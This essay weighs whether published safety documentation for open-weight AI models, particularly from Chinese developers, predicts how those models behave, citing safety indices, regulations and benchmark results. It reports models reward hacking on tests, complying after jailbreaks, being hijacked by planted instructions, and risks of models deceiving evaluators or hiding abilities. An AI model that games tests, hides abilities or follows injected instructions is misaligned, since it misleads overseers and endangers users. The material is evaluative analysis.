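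OpenAI scores 2.28 on the Safety Index and Google scores 2.01, well above every developer in the table. But these grades mostly reflect their closed flagship models. The Transparency Index also assessed closed models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Neither index grades the companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

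A developer can also disclose a lot about safety without disclosing a lot in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google and Mistral no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, but the Safety Index gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing. Chinese developers often publish engineering details but leave out safety tests.

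The first premise is therefore true of safety tests if the comparison is with OpenAI and Meta, but not if it is with Western developers in general. Mistral discloses about as little as its Chinese competitors, and they sometimes disclose more, as DeepSeek did in its paper on R1 and Tencent did with its tests of Hy4.

### Does less disclosure mean less safety work?

Chinese companies report some safety tests to their government but never publish them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice because it relies mainly on public information. Its findings include work that the model cards leave out. The reviewers credit Alibaba with a safety strategy shared between the Qwen team and the company's security team, and Z.ai with some safety research built into its products.

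Rules can also make products safer even if no one publishes test results. Samm Sacks writes in the *Financial Times* that when she visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with new rules on companion chatbots. The rules are meant to prevent conversations that might lead users to harm themselves. Some companies had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores.

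How much a missing result tells a reader depends on how common it is to publish one. Suppose half of all developers test how often their models refuse harmful requests. If four out of five of those that test also publish, a developer that has published nothing has only a 17 per cent chance of having tested:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If developers send their test results to a regulator and only one in ten also publishes them, there is still a 47 per cent chance that a developer with no published results has tested its model. That is only slightly below the 50 per cent a reader would have assumed before looking at the model card.

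Chinese providers have to test refusals for the filing, which helps to excuse a missing refusal rate but not missing tests on biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses such extreme risks, so a company could hardly say that it had already reported these tests to the regulator as required.

#### The "Western lens"

In February 2026, people in the Chinese industry made a broader version of this objection, arguing that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They had reason to be defensive, since more than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

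The defence has some merit. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. A company that has spent months making its chatbot comply with Chinese content rules can therefore sincerely say that it has done a lot of safety work. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 report also found that China's mandatory content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

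China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese standards issued in the name of AI safety build in the Communist Party's control of information. Work on political content does little for a clinic in Kenya that wants to know whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, and the clinic can't ask the Chinese regulator for the test results. If a company publishes weights for the whole world, users elsewhere can reasonably expect some of the results too.

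Chinese officials now list many of the same risks as Western researchers. In September 2026 China's main standards committee for cybersecurity published a framework covering risks such as models gaining access without permission, deceiving evaluators and hiding their abilities. Sacks describes a related report on advanced AI, linked to the internet regulator, that could pass for an American or European memo. It discusses attacks on power grids and hospitals as well as a catastrophic loss of control, and it calls for evaluations before release. These documents don't oblige companies to publish anything, but a model card that reports no such evaluations looks thin by the standards Chinese officials themselves recommend.

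One of the Safety Index's seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and all seven received a summary of the Chinese rules relevant to each area, so the index isn't a purely Western judgement.

Mistral is a Western company, so foreign standards don't explain its score, but it gave a similar defence. After it came last, it told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from training away a model's safeguards. No developer can do that once it has published the model's weights. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a refusal rate.

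Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety, and that most computing power went into training models. He is one person describing a whole industry, and his workplace may have been worse than most, but his account is evidence about the companies' safety work that doesn't depend on what they choose to publish.

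#### Long documents and little work

A company can also publish a lot about safety and do little about it. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how the companies behaved. It can't independently verify what companies report, and assumes that official reports are truthful.

This limits what its grades can show. Only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmark scores, which come from testing the models. The rest depend mostly on company documents, survey answers and news reports. Reviewers could choose their own weights, but if they weighted the indicators in each area equally, the four benchmarks would determine about 7 per cent of the overall score. A company could therefore improve its score considerably by writing better policies, without changing any model.

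### Does safety work make the released model behave better?

"Safety work" can mean testing a model or training it, and only training changes the weights. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss helped the company decide whether to release the model, but it didn't change the weights people downloaded. Alibaba made Qwen3-4B much safer in an experiment that used a guard model to train it. Cards contain mostly test results, so even a long one may reveal little about how carefully the developer trained the model.

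Several models with thin documentation have tested well. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, and Kimi K3 refused nearly all of Mistral's harmful hacking requests. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, has the most detailed published safety evaluation of any Chinese model discussed here, but a common jailbreak got a later version to comply with nearly all of CAISI's malicious requests. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, since R1 is 17 months older than GLM-5.2.

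A newer set of tests supports the same point about Western companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* summarises results from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models and tracks 17 risks. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the best seven places on this measure. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst, but two closed models did worse, Grok 4.7 with a reward-hacking rate of 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 62.8 per cent.

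Gray Swan also ran 15 hijacking attacks on the models. Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than closed ones, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of all, with a 94.3 per cent probability of a successful attack. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments and has published a safety framework. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, at 2.3 per cent. Google's framework covers the whole company, so documentation can't explain why one of its models came last on reward hacking and another came first on resistance to hijacking.

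Results for models that accept images are similarly mixed. Ma and colleagues found that on one set of jailbreaks combining text and pictures, the rate of safe answers dropped to about 60 per cent for both Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro.

Even within the Safety Index, safety documentation and model behaviour don't always match. Z.ai and Alibaba fail on risk assessment, which depends heavily on published tests, but get a C- on current harms, where benchmark scores count. Meta scores higher than both on risk assessment but lower on current harms. Alibaba's strong benchmark results surprised reviewers. Meta's lower grade partly reflects cases involving children's safety on its products, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a downloadable model like Muse Glimmer.

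There is also evidence that less documentation goes with less safety. OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed safety documents in the industry, and its models usually rank at or near the top in these tests. Mistral and DeepSeek publish little, and both did poorly on the Safety Index's benchmarks. But money could explain much of this, because a rich company can afford staff both to write system cards and to train models carefully. If that is the reason, a long card shows that a company has resources, and requiring a small start-up to write one wouldn't make its model safer.

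Filters may also make OpenAI's and Google's hosted models look safer than their weights alone would. So far, the evidence suggests a weak link between documentation and behaviour, with too many exceptions to judge any single model by its model card.

### Does behaviour at release affect harm?

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so the refusal rate on release day is weak evidence of what a determined criminal can do with the model.

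Webster adds that a model is only part of a threat. Anthropic had a skilled security team and a large laboratory's computing power when it announced that its Mythos model could find serious software flaws. A gang that downloads an equally capable model still needs people who know how to use it. Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on who uses them.

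Many harms don't involve a determined attacker, though. If someone hijacks an email assistant, or a teenager gets bad advice from an app whose maker never changed the model, the released model's behaviour affects people directly, and a developer that trained it badly is partly responsible.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible for accidents and careless use but weak for serious crime, where the model's skill matters more. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said, according to The Next Web, meaning that safeguards matter as much as ability. This is a good argument about hosted models, but an attacker can remove a downloadable model's refusals and keep its skill. That makes the dangerous-capability results the most useful part of a model card for judging serious misuse, and they are also where the Chinese cards are thinnest. SemiAnalysis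 found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of hacking, biology and loss of control.

### The same weights with and without a system card

So far the question has been whether a card predicts how a model behaves. A card may also help people even if it predicts nothing about other models, and a thought experiment can separate its usefulness from its predictive value.

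Suppose a developer uploads the same model weights to two websites but publishes a 60-page system card on only one of them. The two copies refuse the same requests and make the same mistakes, so neither is safer.

Two hospitals using identical weights can end up with very different levels of safety. One downloads the file from the first site, reads that planted instructions take control of the model in 28 per cent of attacks, and requires staff to approve every email before the assistant sends it. The other uses the second site. It might take the same precaution anyway or pay for its own tests, but it might also learn of the weakness only when patient records reach a stranger.

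Sacks has argued, according to Semafor, that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. The operator does make many of the important decisions, but needs information about the model to make them well.

A model card changes little for an attacker, who can try thousands of requests on a downloaded copy to find ones that work. A detailed list of successful jailbreaks could save a beginner some time, and high hacking scores might help a criminal choose between models. A developer can avoid most of the jailbreak problem by publishing success rates without the prompts.

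A regulator benefits more from a model card. The European Union's AI Office could compare the developer's figures with its own test results and ask the developer to explain any difference. Without a card, its staff would first have to ask which tests the developer had run. The Chinese internet regulator would gain less, because companies already submit test results to it when they register a chatbot. But it wouldn't necessarily know about a model's hijacking or biological risks, which the filing doesn't focus on.

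### The same card on different weights

Suppose a developer writes an accurate card for a model that refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests. Six months later, the developer trains the model further to make it better at programming, which unintentionally reduces refusals to 50 of every 100. The developer uploads the new weights with the old card.

A school that trusts the card may decide it doesn't need a guard model. If its pupils send 1,000 harmful requests in a year, the model will answer about 500 of them, while the school expects about 50. The school would have been better off with no card, because it might then have tested the model or added a filter.

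A false safety claim in a model card doesn't mislead an attacker, who can try the model and find that it complies with harmful requests. A regulator can't tell from the documents whether the claim is true and has to test the model to find out. If the tests show that it is false, the card is evidence that the developer made a false claim, which the regulator wouldn't have if the developer had published nothing.

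Some model cards already rely on documentation written for a different model or version. Z.ai refers readers of the GLM-5.3 card to its report on GLM-5, an earlier model with much weaker hacking skills. The card for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer gives results that Meta reported for the uncompressed model, although compression rounds the weights and may slightly change how a model behaves. Hundreds of thousands of models derived from Qwen could also carry over claims from the original.

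SemiAnalysis's strict rule makes more sense in this light. The firm doesn't credit a small model with the results of a larger model in the same family. This undercounts the testing companies have done, but it avoids treating a result for one set of weights as evidence about another.

Developers could reduce the problem by including a digital fingerprint of the tested file in the card. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different code. A host could then check in a few minutes whether the results are for the file it downloaded, but not whether they are true.

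### What disclosure adds when two models behave alike

When a developer publishes a safety claim, outsiders can test it. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that R1 was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models, and claimed that a separate risk-control system on its own service solved the problem. The China Media Project, an independent research group, then tested DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the researchers easily obtained instructions for making dangerous substances. They got similar results from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

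The researchers didn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. Their test of DeepSeek was still more informative than their test of Alibaba, because it cast doubt on the specific claim that the risk-control system made up for the model's weakness. The Alibaba test could show only that the chatbot had a flaw.

Disclosure also helps hosts decide which safeguards to add, provided they get it in time. A company that installs a model in its first week needs to know the hijacking rate that week. Of the 31 Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found a safety result, 22 had none available at launch. Their results may be useful to researchers, but they came too late for the companies that built on the models first.

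Finally, a company that has made a specific statement is easier to hold to its word. This may soon matter more in China. According to Sacks, the Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable when their systems injure people or damage property. Some academics with government ties want to go further and require AI providers to prove that they weren't at fault. If that became law, a company with dated test results could defend itself much more easily in court than one without any, even if their models behaved the same. Companies would then have a reason to test and keep records, though they could still keep the results private until somebody sued.

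Publishing safety results can also hurt a company. DeepSeek's critics took their most damaging statistic from DeepSeek's own papers, while Alibaba's card for Qwen3.8 contains no safety figures. A cautious company might conclude that it is better to publish nothing. Companies also now cooperate less with outside assessments. Stanford CRFM reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted for the 2025 Transparency Index agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. If customers and reviewers want more safety figures, they will have to treat a missing result as worse than a mediocre one.
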